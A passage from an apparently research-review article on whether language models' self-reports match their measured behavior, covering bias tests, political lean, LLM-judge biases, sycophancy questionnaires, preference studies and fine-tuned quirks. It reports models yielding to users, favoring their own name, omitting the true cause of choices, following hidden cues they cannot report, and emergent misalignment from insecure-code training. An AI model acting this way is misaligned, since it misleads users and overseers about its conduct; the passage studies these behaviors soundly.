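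*Could you be wrong* (2025) reports that ChatGPT, when prompted to reconsider its answers to the word test, immediately pointed out the bias in its pairings. This shows that it could recognize a stereotype in text, but it didn't need to know anything about its own tendencies to do so. The pairings were already in the conversation, and another model reading them could have made the same criticism.

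In a real self-report, a model would predict its pairings or decisions in advance. Blandfort and Pawar's DiscrimEval test comes closest to this, and the models' predictions about themselves were no more accurate than their answers about AI agents in general. Kocielnik and colleagues asked models about their intentions and found that intending to be unbiased was inversely related to results on an association test.

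### Newer models and the effect of reasoning

Bai and colleagues saw very little improvement in GPT-4o, which OpenAI released while they were revising the study. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (Apsel and Jones, 2026) repeated the word test on newer models. It used 15 of the stereotypes and ran each 50 times with and without step-by-step reasoning.

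| Model | Average score without reasoning | Average score with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 (without) and o3 (with) | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.46 |

The Claude result is the clearest because it compares the same model with reasoning on and off. The GPT row compares two different models, and Llama has no reasoning mode, so it was only prompted to think step by step.

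Apsel and Jones also tested neutral words that usually appear near positive or negative ones, such as "restore" and "cause". Reasoning made no significant difference to how models paired these words. They suggest that reasoning brings in values learned during training, which cover race and gender but not neutral words like "restore". A model that reasons may also recognize a famous test of prejudice and answer accordingly. Apsel and Jones acknowledge that a lower score on this task need not mean less bias elsewhere.

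The same statement, such as "I don't associate women with the home", could then be roughly true of Claude Opus 4.1 with reasoning on and false with it off.

### Stated and indirect stereotypes side by side

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit vs. Implicit*, compared the stereotypes six models endorsed when asked directly with those they showed in an indirect test on the same topics. In the indirect test, a model filled two blanks in a sentence like "___ relates to science as ___ relates to art", choosing from a mixed list of words for two groups. In the direct test, it rated its agreement with a sentence that already named the groups. On age, GPT-4o filled in the blanks stereotypically 72% of the time but never agreed with the stereotype. On gender and occupation, it filled them in stereotypically 97% of the time and agreed with the stereotype 26% of the time.

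Zhao and colleagues call the direct test "self-reflection", but in it the model gives its view on a sentence about social groups rather than describing its earlier answers. The two percentages also have different baselines. A model that put one word from each group into the blanks at random would get a stereotyped result half the time, so 72% is a moderate lean and not the opposite of 0%. On race, all six models scored between 27% and 46%, which is no evidence of a racial stereotype unless they gave the reverse of the stereotype even less often. The occupations came from US labor statistics and differ greatly in their share of women, so a model that agreed with a sentence about one of them may have been reporting the statistics.

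Zhao and colleagues also trained two small Llama models on human preferences for harmless answers and tested them every 100 steps. The models' agreement with stereotypes fell steadily, to almost zero in the larger model, but they kept filling in blanks with stereotypes at about the same rate. This supports Contreras's suggestion that post-training can change what a model says without a matching change in what it does.

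### Claims of political neutrality

When asked about their politics, chatbots often say they have no political views. This could mean that the model has no convictions, which no questionnaire can check, or that it is supposed to stay neutral, which is a statement of policy. It could also mean that the model's answers favor neither side, and only this claim can be compared with measured behavior.

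Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *Only a Little to the Left*, measured lean with 89 statements from the Political Compass and the World Values Survey, a long-running academic survey. They used each statement in its original form, in a reworded form and in a version expressing the opposite view. They also varied the request in ten ways, nine of which left the model free to answer in its own words. A classifier then labeled each response as agreeing, disagreeing, neutral or unrelated. Leaving out the unrelated responses, the measure is:

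support for a side = share of answers agreeing with its statements − share disagreeing

lean = (support for the right − support for the left) / 2

The result runs from −1 (left) to +1 (right). Suppose a model agrees with 60% of left-wing statements and disagrees with 20%, and agrees with 30% of right-wing statements and disagrees with 50%. Its support is 0.4 for the left and −0.2 for the right, so its lean is (−0.2 − 0.4) / 2 = −0.3. A model that agreed with everything would score 0, so a general tendency to agree isn't mistaken for a political lean.

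Faulborn and colleagues tested eleven models and found that post-trained models generally leaned further left than models without that training. The size of the lean often changed with the wording, and the Political Compass test exaggerated it for some models, including GPT-3.5. The researchers also say that some of its items are worded in a way that steers the answer.

### How a forced choice exaggerates lean

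Even good questions can exaggerate a lean if, like those in the Political Compass, they offer no neutral option. A model writing freely might give balanced answers to 80 of 100 statements, side with the left on 12 and side with the right on 8, a net lean of 4 points to the left. If it had to pick a side every time and chose the left in 60% of the balanced cases, it would give 60 left-wing answers and 40 right-wing ones, a lean of 20 points. If the left-wing option were slightly more likely in all the balanced cases and the model always picked the likelier option, the lean would be 84 points.

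All three numbers describe the same invented model. The forced answers correctly show which side it picks when it has to choose, but they are weak evidence of how one-sided a user would find its ordinary answers. The word-association test has the same limitation. A model can't decline to pair "joyful" with one of the two names, so a weak but consistent preference can produce the maximum score.

Free-text measures have a different weakness because the answers have to be classified. Faulborn and colleagues discarded about a third of their data because the classifier's confidence was too low. If hedged answers were harder to classify than partisan ones, the remaining answers would look more one-sided than the full set.

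A chatbot that claims neutrality could therefore be wrong, or it could be fairly describing the 80 balanced answers. The prompts in this study asked for opinions on statements rather than the model's own place on a left–right scale, so comparing the results with chatbots' claims of neutrality combines two separate kinds of evidence. The study also used early models, such as GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and small versions of Llama and Mistral, and their lean may not carry over to current assistants. To test the claim directly, researchers could ask a model how often its free-text answers to a given set of statements would favor each side, score those answers, and add the generic-agent question as a control.

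### The swap test for position bias

When LLM judges compare two responses, they can favor one for its place, its length or its author. Suppose that a judge takes the swap test, the usual check for position bias, and sees each of 100 pairs in both orders:

| Choice across the two orders | Pairs |
|---|---|
| The same response both times | 75 |
| Whichever response came first both times | 20 |
| Whichever response came second both times | 5 |

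The judge's consistency is 75%, and it leans toward the first position by 20 − 5 = 15 points. Counting only how often it picks the first response would make the problem look smaller. It picks the first response once in each of the 75 consistent pairs and twice in each of the 20 pairs where it picks the first response in both orders. That makes 75 + 40 = 115 of 200 comparisons, or 57.5%.

A judge can be inconsistent without having a position bias, though. One that tossed a coin each time would be consistent on only half the pairs but would favor neither position. Measuring position bias therefore also requires knowing which position the judge chose when it was inconsistent.

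*The Judge Can Debias Itself* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports how often models judging 500 pairs of chatbot responses chose the same response when their order was swapped. Claude Opus 4.6 did so for 87.4% of pairs, Gemma 4 26B for 83.7% and GPT-OSS 120B for 80.0%.

### Longer answers and a model's own answers

Yin and colleagues measured length bias with math problems on which a judge that prefers longer answers will sometimes pick a wrong one. Opus chose correctly 94.0% of the time and Gemma 76.4%. The study gives no accuracy for similar pairs of equal length, so some of Gemma's errors may have been mistakes in math. Models' self-reports of verbosity concern only their habit of writing long answers, which is distinct from preferring such answers when judging.

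Self-preference is harder to isolate. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji, 2025) reviews earlier research in which models rated their own writing and judgments above those of other models, with some of this preference remaining after researchers accounted for quality. But a judge may favor text because it is familiar, or because it is in a style the judge considers good and therefore also uses. In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) found that models choosing between items with similar content picked those described in AI-written prose more often than people did. A judge that says it prefers its own answers might therefore actually prefer AI writing in general.

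### Recognizing, admitting and correcting a bias

A model judge may be able to define position bias without detecting it in a particular judgment. It may also change a judgment without reporting that the first one was biased. Yin and colleagues tested two ways to get judges to correct themselves. In one, the prompt named and described a bias before the model judged. In the other, the model judged normally, answered whether that judgment showed the named bias, and then judged again with its analysis in context.

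Besides position, length and authority, they added four types of bias: following a claimed majority, preferring a positive tone, trusting confident wording and being impressed by professional formatting. The authority test paired a plain, correct answer with a wrong one that cited invented research. The table gives the results for Claude Opus 4.6 as percentages, with consistency in the position row and accuracy in the others.

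| Bias | Normal prompt | Warned in advance | After reviewing its judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 87.4 | 85.6 | 91.8 |
| Length | 94.0 | 95.2 | 98.6 |
| Majority opinion | 95.4 | 96.8 | 97.4 |
| Positive tone | 86.4 | 90.8 | 89.8 |
| Authority | 78.8 | 90.6 | 84.4 |
| Confidence | 99.0 | 99.0 | 99.4 |
| Formatting | 97.6 | 96.8 | 98.4 |

Self-review improved the result in 20 of 21 combinations of model and bias. Warnings improved it in 13, worsened it in seven and made no difference in one. A warning about formatting made all three models slightly worse.

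These figures measure correction, but they can't show how accurately models report their own bias, because Yin and colleagues don't say how often the models' yes-or-no verdicts on that bias were right. The instructions also discouraged reports of bias by telling the reviewing model to answer "No" in any ambiguous case. A proper test would need to count both the biased judgments a model identifies and the unbiased ones it wrongly calls biased.

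Tests of authority bias show that a model can recognize a problem with an answer without correcting its judgment. Opus initially chose the wrong answer in 106 of 500 cases. A warning fixed 62 of these, but self-review fixed only 28. In one case, the question was what link Andrew Wakefield's paper on autism had confirmed. The judge chose an answer that cited the paper as documenting a link with vaccination. The reviewing model recognized that the paper was fraudulent but still denied that the judgment was biased, on the grounds that the answer addressed the question more directly. Nobody can tell whether this denial was correct, because the judge had given no reason for its choice.

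Part of the improvement also depends on naming the bias in the review prompt. When the prompt mentioned only "any systematic bias", Opus's improvement fell from 4.6 points to 0.8 on length and from 5.6 to 2.0 on authority. On position, the general prompt worked as well as the specific one. The study didn't include a second look with no mention of bias, so some of the gains may come simply from reconsidering the answer.

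As a control, Yin and colleagues told Opus either that the judgment under review was its own or that it came from a different model. The results never differed by more than 0.8 percentage points, so Opus seems to have reviewed the judgment without drawing on special knowledge of how it had reached it. Blandfort and Pawar found the same when they told models that a behavioral record was their own.

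### A preference that follows the model's name

Lehr and colleagues studied a different form of self-preference, in which models favor their own name and anything connected with it. They gave models the word-association test with the names of rival assistants. On the public websites, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 made 87% to 98% of their pairings in their own favor, matching their own name with words like "wonderful" and the rival's with words like "terrible".

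The preference vanished when GPT-4o was accessed through OpenAI's programming interface, where it favored itself in only 51% to 53% of pairings. The website gives the model a standing instruction identifying it as ChatGPT, but the interface doesn't. Without that instruction, GPT-4o said it was Claude 2.0 when asked "Which version of Claude are you?", although this was a leading question.

This let Lehr and colleagues assign identities. Each percentage in the table is the share of pairings that favored the model's real name over the rival's.

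| Model and rival | Told its real identity | Told it was the rival |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o against Gemini | 94.3% | 0.2% |
| GPT-4o against Claude | 91.2% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash against GPT | 98.9% | 55.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash against Claude | 89.5% | 11.8% |

In three of the four comparisons, a false identity reversed the preference. In the fourth, it left Gemini with no clear preference. The same thing happened when Lehr and colleagues told models they were Kingo, an assistant that doesn't exist.

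Word associations don't always carry over to decisions. Lehr and colleagues cite work in which GPT-4o strongly paired men with male-dominated jobs but did not systematically favor men when choosing people for them. They therefore also had models rate job candidates and products on a 7-point scale. When GPT-4o identified as ChatGPT, it rated a medical chatbot's safety 4.77 if GPT powered it and 4.61 if Gemini did. When told it was Gemini, it gave ratings of 4.57 and 5.12, respectively. Across all such tests, models favored the option linked to their assigned identity in 20 of 24 cases. Telling them to be neutral and unbiased made almost no difference.

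Lehr and colleagues take this last result as evidence against role-play, since a model playing a requested part should also play a neutral one when told to. The argument isn't decisive, because a model could treat loyalty to its maker as part of the character and ignore the request. Either way, whether "I favor OpenAI's products" is true of GPT-4o depends on a line of text that the user usually can't see. An accurate self-report would have to state that the model favors whichever assistant it has been told it is.

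### Admissions that research papers could supply

A model that correctly reports any of these biases in general terms may only be repeating published research on language models. Since at least 2023, papers have described LLM judges' preferences for the first response, for longer answers and for their own output. The left-wing lean of chatbots and the tendency to pair men with careers and women with family are just as well documented. The training data of recent models probably includes all of these findings.

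Self-preference by name is a newer finding. A model trained before 2025 couldn't have learned about it from Lehr and colleagues' study, but it could have predicted that a company's assistant would favor the company.

More specific admissions would be harder to explain by published research. For example, a judge might say that it favors the second response, contrary to the usual finding, or predict which pairs it will judge differently when their order is swapped. If the swap test confirmed this, and the same model gave a different and less accurate answer about LLM judges in general, published research alone would not explain the admission.

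## When stated intentions and preferences predict choices

People's broad personality traits rarely correlate above 0.20 with a specific behavior, whereas their stated intention to do a specific thing correlates with doing it at about 0.47. Kocielnik and colleagues therefore tested whether narrower questions would predict models' behavior better than the personality scales that had failed to predict it in the earlier study by Han and colleagues.

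### Asking about one intended behavior

Their questionnaire came from psychology's Theory of Planned Behavior, which holds that a person's intention to act depends on their attitude to the act, the social pressure they feel and the control they think they have. Eleven models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.3 70B, rated 13 statements on a scale from 1 to 7 and then did a task. The four tasks were versions of those Han and colleagues used: the card game for risk-taking, the moral dilemmas in which a user contradicts the model's first answer, the questions about confidence, and the word-association test for implicit bias.

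Before the dilemmas, each model filled out a questionnaire about one of two policies for the task. It rated statements such as "I intend to follow independent judgement consistently", or equivalent statements about deferring to the user when uncertain. The model received no instruction to act on its answers. Kocielnik and colleagues repeated this for each policy under 27 combinations of randomness, seed and system prompt, which gave about 54 data points per model and task.

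The models did the task either after the questionnaire in the same conversation or in a new conversation with no record of their answers. The new conversation is closer to ordinary use, since someone who relies on a model's self-report usually wants to know how it will act in later conversations. The table gives the average within-model correlation between a model's ratings of a policy and how well its behavior fit that policy.

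| Task | Same conversation | Separate conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-taking | +0.22 | +0.12 |
| Sycophancy | +0.47 | −0.07 |
| Honesty about confidence | +0.67 | +0.53 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 |

Excluding implicit bias, the average correlation in the same conversation was 0.40, which is within the range found in people. Big Five traits reached at most 0.07 on the same three tasks. Kocielnik and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is uneven, because only the narrow questionnaire named the policy just before the task. The sycophancy figure uses the statements about intention, but the researchers' theory had matched this task with the statements about social pressure, which correlated with behavior at only 0.19.

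### What a correlation within one model leaves untested

Suppose two models both rate independent judgment 6 and deference 3. One gives in on 10% of dilemmas and the other on 40%, whichever policy the questionnaire names. If the behavioral score is the share of answers that fit the named policy, the first model scores 90% for independence and 10% for deference, and the second scores 60% and 40%. The correlation between ratings and scores is +1 for both models, although the second gives in four times as often. It would be −1 for a third model with the same ratings that gave in 60% of the time.

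A high correlation of this kind doesn't show that a model has described its level of sycophancy correctly, or that it is more independent than a model with lower ratings. It also doesn't show that the answer is specific to the model, since all three invented models gave the same answer.

In the real data, the points for sycophancy, honesty and implicit bias similarly formed two clusters, one for each policy, so the correlations mostly reflect the difference between policies. Only the card game showed a gradual relationship within each policy.

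Kocielnik and colleagues also checked whether models that endorsed a policy more strongly than other models followed it more closely. For sycophancy, a model one standard deviation higher in intention scored 0.16 standard deviations higher in behavior, with an interval from −0.25 to 0.57. For honesty, the figure was 0.14 (−0.40 to 0.67). With eleven models, the study could detect only a strong relationship, so these results lend little support to the researchers' suggestion that self-reports are useful for choosing between models.

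The negative correlation for implicit bias has two possible explanations. Kocielnik and colleagues compare it to people who try hard to suppress a prejudice and end up showing more of it, though they don't claim that a model's intention causes its bias. A simpler explanation is that the correlation may come from the scoring. If models endorse unbiased sorting more than quick, intuitive sorting but pair the words stereotypically under both policies, the correlation is negative, as it was for the third invented model. The models' ratings changed a great deal with the policy, but their word pairings barely changed. When the researchers compared matched runs using raw bias scores, the correlation was weakly positive (+0.16) instead of strongly negative. Under either explanation, the stated intention to be unbiased was a poor guide to the pairings.

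### How an earlier answer changes later behavior

The models' self-reports were fairly stable between the two versions of the experiment, correlating at 0.59, so changes in them are unlikely to explain why the sycophancy correlation vanished across conversations. Sycophantic behavior correlated at only −0.02 between versions. For Qwen3 235B the correlation was −0.96, meaning that the settings in which it best fit the named policy in one version tended to be those in which it fit worst in the other. Implicit bias barely changed, with a correlation of 0.98.

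Average behavior shows what the questionnaires did.

| Questionnaire earlier in the conversation | Gave in to the user | Cards turned over (of 32) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55% | 8.9 |
| Independent judgment, or avoiding losses | 0% | 8.1 |
| Deferring when uncertain, or seeking gains | 43% | 18.9 |
| Big Five personality | 17% | 13.2 |

Models almost entirely stopped giving in after they rated statements about independent judgment. This is strong evidence of priming, in which an earlier answer influences later behavior. The questionnaire was meant to predict the models' behavior, but answering it changed that behavior until the conversation ended.

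Even the personality questionnaire, which mentioned neither policy, cut the rate of giving in by more than two-thirds. A safety tester who asks a model about sycophancy and then measures it in the same conversation will probably underestimate it. Kocielnik and colleagues recommend asking and testing in separate conversations.

### Two consistent models and thirty personas

Only Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B kept a clearly positive average correlation across separate conversations. Haiku's fell from 0.75 in a single conversation to 0.65 across separate ones, while Llama's rose from 0.38 to 0.66. Qwen3 235B's dropped from 0.72 to −0.14. The surviving honesty correlation averaged 0.53 but varied widely between models. It was at least 0.86 for Haiku, Llama and Qwen and at most 0.15 for seven others.

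Even the consistent models were not accurate about everything. Haiku's correlation for implicit bias in the same conversation was −0.97. Both models also did poorly in other studies. The claim in Blandfort and Pawar's study that a model would never abandon a correct answer came from Llama, and Haiku's description of its working habits in Song and colleagues' study fit other models better than it fit Haiku.

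The other nine models might have been inconsistent because a random seed and a short system prompt gave them no stable identity across conversations. To test this, Kocielnik and colleagues assigned each model 30 personas, such as a former Olympic discus thrower and a retired Saudi businessman. The personas made self-reports steadier across conversations in 75% of combinations of model and task. But none of the nine models became consistent, and the two that had been consistent became less so, with Haiku falling to 0.40 and Llama to 0.50. The average correlation for sycophancy rose only from −0.07 to +0.09.

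Han and colleagues had seen something similar when they told models to play an agreeable character. A company that gives its assistant a persona may therefore get a stable, distinctive self-description without matching behavior.

### Preferences measured in separate queries

Statements of preference can be checked in the same way. *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested five unnamed frontier models. The researchers, mainly at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, asked each model which of two entities it preferred, for all 2,556 pairs of 72 entities that a person might donate to. They put every question in a separate query so that an earlier answer could not prime a later choice. The resulting order agreed closely with the models' direct rankings of 36 of the entities (0.91 to 0.92).

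When the models then advised a user on which of two entities to support, their advice closely followed their stated preferences, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. When they divided a hypothetical $100,000 among 36 entities, the correlations were 0.80 to 0.91. The models also refused more often to give advice about entities they had ranked low (correlations of 0.57 to 0.83).

The match between stated preferences and advice is less impressive than it looks, because asking a model which entity it prefers is much like asking it which one the user should support. The advice prompt also included a statement that the decision was subjective, which may have led the model to give its own view.

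A stricter test used reading-comprehension questions. Models answered them to help a user in a competition whose winnings would go to a named entity, but the entity had no bearing on the right answer. Two models were more accurate when they preferred the entity, one was less accurate, and two showed no significant relationship. The effects were tiny. One of the two models that did better for preferred entities answered 88.9% of questions correctly for its least preferred entities and 89.5% for its most preferred.

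On longer tasks that required web research or hacking, Slama and colleagues found no significant effect in any model, though they caution that with ten entities and five runs per task, they could have missed a small one. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tried to use models' preferences to motivate better work and also found no reliable effect. But *Value Leakage* (2026) found that models' persistence in an agentic task depended on who would receive the resulting donation. These results don't necessarily conflict, because a model could keep trying for longer without succeeding more often.

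### General principles and particular cases

Economists distinguish stated preferences, which people report, from revealed preferences, which researchers infer from people's choices. Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, applied the distinction to language models with 23 general questions. They asked each question in ten paraphrases, then presented specific cases that involved the same principle. Their simplest measure is:

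deviation = |share of specific choices that follow a principle − share of general answers that endorse it|

The average deviation was 0.37 for GPT-4.1 and 0.36 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. In one example, GPT agreed that sacrificing one life to save five is morally acceptable. It then chose to swerve a car away from five pedestrians if the car would hit one other pedestrian, but not if it would hit two.

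That last choice doesn't contradict the general answer, because a person can accept one death to save five without accepting two. Some of the general questions also weren't about the model. One was whether people put looks before money when choosing a partner, and in the specific cases GPT had to choose a date as Peter or as Kate. It picked the more attractive partner as Peter and the richer one as Kate, and explained Kate's choice by compatibility without mentioning gender. This is good evidence that gender affected the choice and that the explanation left it out, but GPT had not stated a dating preference of its own.

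Chance probably accounts for some of the deviation too. If a model picked at random in ten general answers and ten specific ones, the two shares would differ by about 0.18 on average.

Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, raise the more basic objection that Gu and colleagues were comparing two kinds of stated answer, since the specific cases were hypothetical and the model faced no consequences from its choice. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) comes closer to comparing stated preferences with real choices. It estimated preferences from models' answers to questions and used them to predict the final round of several games, where a player no longer has to plan ahead. Predicted and actual outcomes differed most consistently in the model's own payoff. For the partner's payoff and the environment, the difference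 depended on the game and the model.

### When a model may answer "it depends"

Gu and colleagues also tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet but excluded it from the comparison because it gave neutral answers to 84% of the general questions on average. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) tested 24 models and found that whether a study accepts neutral answers can completely change its result.

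Mahajan and colleagues compared models' stated and revealed preferences among 16 values, such as truthfulness, privacy and creativity. For stated preferences, they asked a model which of two values mattered more. For revealed preferences, they had it choose between two actions in each of 3,000 dilemmas that set values against each other. They ranked the values both ways and correlated the rankings, first when the model had to choose every time and then when it could also answer "equal preference" or "depends".

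When models had to choose both in the questions about values and in the dilemmas, the correlations varied widely. Allowing neutral answers about values, but not in the dilemmas, raised the correlations considerably, from about 0.2 to about 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B. When models could be neutral in both parts, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many models.

The correlation improved because models could answer neutrally instead of having to choose when their preferences were weak. Sixteen values make 120 pairs. If a model has a firm preference on 40 of them and is indifferent on the rest, a forced choice adds 80 arbitrary answers that count as much as the 40 real ones. Mahajan and colleagues discarded neutral answers, which removed most of this noise. The higher correlation therefore applies only to comparisons in which a model stated a preference, and models gave neutral answers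 to between 48% and 100% of the questions about values.

Discarding neutral answers to the dilemmas had the opposite effect, because it often left too few choices to rank the values reliably. The low correlations in that version mostly reflect that many models don't commit to either action when they have the option not to, so they are weak evidence that models act against their stated values.

Mahajan and colleagues also gave each model its own stated ranking as a standing instruction before the dilemmas. If models merely failed to apply their values in context, this reminder should have helped. It helped a few small models, but many models, including all the Claude models, became less consistent with their rankings. The sycophancy questionnaire, by contrast, strongly affected the next task. It specified a single policy for that task, whereas a ranking of 16 values doesn't show which of them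 a given dilemma involves.

### Preferences that most models share

Wang and colleagues had 20 models choose between two questions, drawn from ten categories, and then answer the one they had picked. Nearly every model's favorite category was questions designed to show what models write when they can write about anything. Explaining concepts and troubleshooting came next, while all 20 models avoided ethical judgments and requests for recommendations. The typical correlation between two models' rankings of the categories was about 0.79.

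A model that says it would rather explain a concept than recommend a product is therefore probably right, but almost any other model could correctly say the same. The forum post *Do LLMs Have Desires?* likewise describes stated preferences as broadly similar across models, such as favoring outcomes that save more lives.

Wang and colleagues also found a form of sycophancy that a pushback test can't detect. All 20 models tended to avoid questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome. The average effect implies that they would choose such a question over an otherwise similar one only about 14% of the time. A model could truthfully say that it gives honest answers under pressure and still avoid the questions that call for them. But because the tendency was so widespread, a model could also admit to it correctly just by describing language models in general.

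Models differed more in their preferences about work. When they chose between tasks from different industries, two models' rankings typically correlated at 0.5 to 0.6, and some pairs barely agreed or slightly disagreed. Predicting these choices would test self-knowledge better, because a description of the typical model would fit many models poorly. Wang and colleagues did not ask models to make these predictions.

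### When statements matched conduct, and for which model

Statements matched later choices most closely when the choice posed nearly the same question, as with donation advice. Stated intentions also predicted behavior when the questionnaire was still in the conversation, though for sycophancy this was because the questionnaire had changed the behavior. The best evidence that statements predict behavior across separate conversations is for statements about confidence, and it comes mainly from three models. Stated values predicted choices better when models could decline to rank values they had no firm view on. Stated preferences were a poor guide to how well a model would perform a task.

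None of these studies ruled out the possibility that the models gave generic answers that would describe other models equally well. Kocielnik and colleagues correlated each model's ratings only with its own behavior, so they can't tell whether another model's ratings would have fit equally well. Slama and colleagues did not report whether one model's preferences predicted another's advice, and Mahajan and colleagues compared each model's stated values only with that model's choices. Gu and colleagues measured how far each model departed from its own general answers but did not check whether those answers fit the other model better.

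The missing comparison would take little extra work, because each study gave the same items to all its models. Slama and colleagues, for example, could correlate Model A's stated preferences with Model B's donation advice for the same 72 entities. If that correlation were also around 0.95, the original match would show that the models had similar preferences about which causes deserve money. If it were much lower, the stated preferences would contain information specific to the model that gave them.

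## Reports by models with deliberately trained tendencies

When a model accurately describes a tendency that most assistants share, it may only be guessing from what assistants are generally like. Researchers can avoid this problem by training a model to have a quirk, meaning a tendency that assistants normally lack. They then know the correct self-report, and a description of a typical assistant would be wrong. The same model before this training serves as a control, because if it gives the same answer, the answer didn't come from the quirk.

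In a stricter version of the test, researchers train two copies of a model to have opposite tendencies. If the copies relied only on a general theory of AI assistants to describe themselves, they would both give the same answer, which could be right for only one of them.

### Risk-seeking models that call themselves risk-seeking

*Tell Me About Yourself* (Betley et al., 2025) reported the first main positive result. The study used fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a narrower set of examples. Some models learned from examples of risky choices, such as taking a 50% chance of a large reward over a smaller guaranteed one, and others learned from safe choices. The examples never labeled an option as risky or safe. Afterwards, with no examples in the prompt, models trained on risky choices tended to describe themselves as risk-seeking, and models trained on safe choices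 as risk-averse.

Betley and colleagues also trained models to write insecure code and to play Make Me Say, a game in which the model steers an unsuspecting partner into saying a secret word. Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues repeated all three experiments on open models in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025). For example, they asked the models "Which do you prefer: risk or safety?" and had them rate the security of their code from 0 to 100. After standard fine-tuning, the answers reflected the trained behavior 100% of the time for risk, 82% for insecure code, and 72% and 68% for two secret words.

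Some of these questions were easy. Guessing would give the right answer half the time when the model had to choose between risk and safety in one word, and one question told the model that it had been fine-tuned to choose between lotteries in a particular way. The results table has no row for models without this training, so it doesn't show how much the training changed the answers.

### One internal shift behind the choice and the report

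A model might describe itself as cautious without having examined its own choices. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, found that training Gemma 3 12B on safe or risky choices mostly added a nearly constant vector, or list of numbers, to the model's internal activity. Adding such a vector directly to the original model produced the same self-reports. The words most closely associated with one safety vector included "cautious" and "lowering".

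A single vector that pushes a model toward caution can change both its choices and how it describes itself. Bozoukov and colleagues got similar results for insecure code and the game Make Me Say. The vectors for risk and insecure code pointed in unrelated directions, so the training does not seem to have activated a general ability to observe oneself.

A report produced this way can still be true and can help someone who wants to know what a model has learned, but this depends on the training having changed behavior and self-description together. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) found that changing one does not reliably change the other. Shifting models' internal activity toward descriptions of a risk-taker or of a personality changed their self-reports in 31 of 40 tests but their risk-taking in none of 40. Shifts derived from the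 models' own choices changed their behavior but had only weak and inconsistent effects on their self-reports.

### Tendencies that depend on a cue

Many ordinary tendencies show up only in certain circumstances, as sycophancy does when a user objects. Wang and colleagues tested a conditional quirk by training Gemma to take risks when a hidden cue appeared in the prompt and to play safe otherwise. The model learned the rule almost perfectly and followed it on new examples. But when the researchers asked about the hidden condition, its answers were less accurate than the original model's.

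Betley and colleagues had more success with the same kind of quirk, so the failure isn't universal. Wang and colleagues tested only one fairly small model, but their result shows that a model can reliably follow a condition without being able to report that the condition exists.

### Stating the weights behind a choice

"Risk-seeking" is a broad label, and a model could arrive at it in many ways. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, asked for something more precise. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on choices made by 100 characters, each choosing between two options of one type. Macbeth, for example, chose between condos. The options differed on five attributes, such as ceiling height and floor area, and each character preferred the option with the higher score:

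score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + w₃a₃ + w₄a₄ + w₅a₅

Here a is the value of an attribute and w is its weight, drawn at random between −100 and +100. The models saw 50 choices per character but never the weights. They could not guess the weights from common sense, because the random draw made Macbeth, for example, as likely to prefer low ceilings as high ones.

Plunkett and colleagues used 5,000 new choices to estimate the weights each model had learned. In separate conversations, they asked the model how heavily it would weigh each attribute when choosing as that character. The table gives the correlations between the reported weights and the learned ones.

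| Model giving the report | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original, without the trained preferences | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| After training on the choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| After further training in reporting weights | 0.74 | 0.75 |

*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) calls this the most carefully controlled positive result in research on the subject. The original models' near-zero scores rule out background knowledge as the main explanation, and the separate conversations prevented the models from inferring their weights from their own choices. A correlation of 0.54 leaves about 70% of the variation in the weights unexplained. According to Plunkett and colleagues, the best comparable figure for people is about 0.80.

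The researchers further trained the model on correct reports for half the characters and tested it on the other half. The training also improved reports about 100 new characters whose preferences the researchers had not trained, from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o mini. The improvement on the new characters is weaker evidence of self-knowledge because their preferences were not set by random weights. A model could use its ideas about what Jean Valjean wants from a breakfast cereal both to choose for him and to report his priorities, and another model might share those ideas.

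Plunkett and colleagues don't claim that the models introspected. Training on the choices may have incidentally taught the models to state the right weights. The models were also describing how they choose when playing Macbeth, which differs from describing their own habits as assistants.

A follow-up, *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026), trained Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters on the same 100 characters. Only the largest showed signs of reporting the random preferences accurately, and only late in training. In a lightly trained version of that model, performance on the choices rose only modestly between an early checkpoint and a later one, to 0.92, while the accuracy of its reports rose sharply, to 0.83, even though it had not been trained to report anything. The model had therefore learned most of the behavior before it could describe it.

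### Harmful models that call themselves aligned

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, can make it harmful on unrelated topics too. This effect, called emergent misalignment, makes it possible to test whether a model's description of itself reflects changes that go well beyond what its training examples showed.

*Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff, 2026) describes training three sizes of GPT-4.1 on wrong trivia answers or insecure code, then retraining them on correct answers or secure code. Across the 12 resulting models and the three originals, self-rated misalignment largely tracked measured harmfulness, with a correlation of 0.79.

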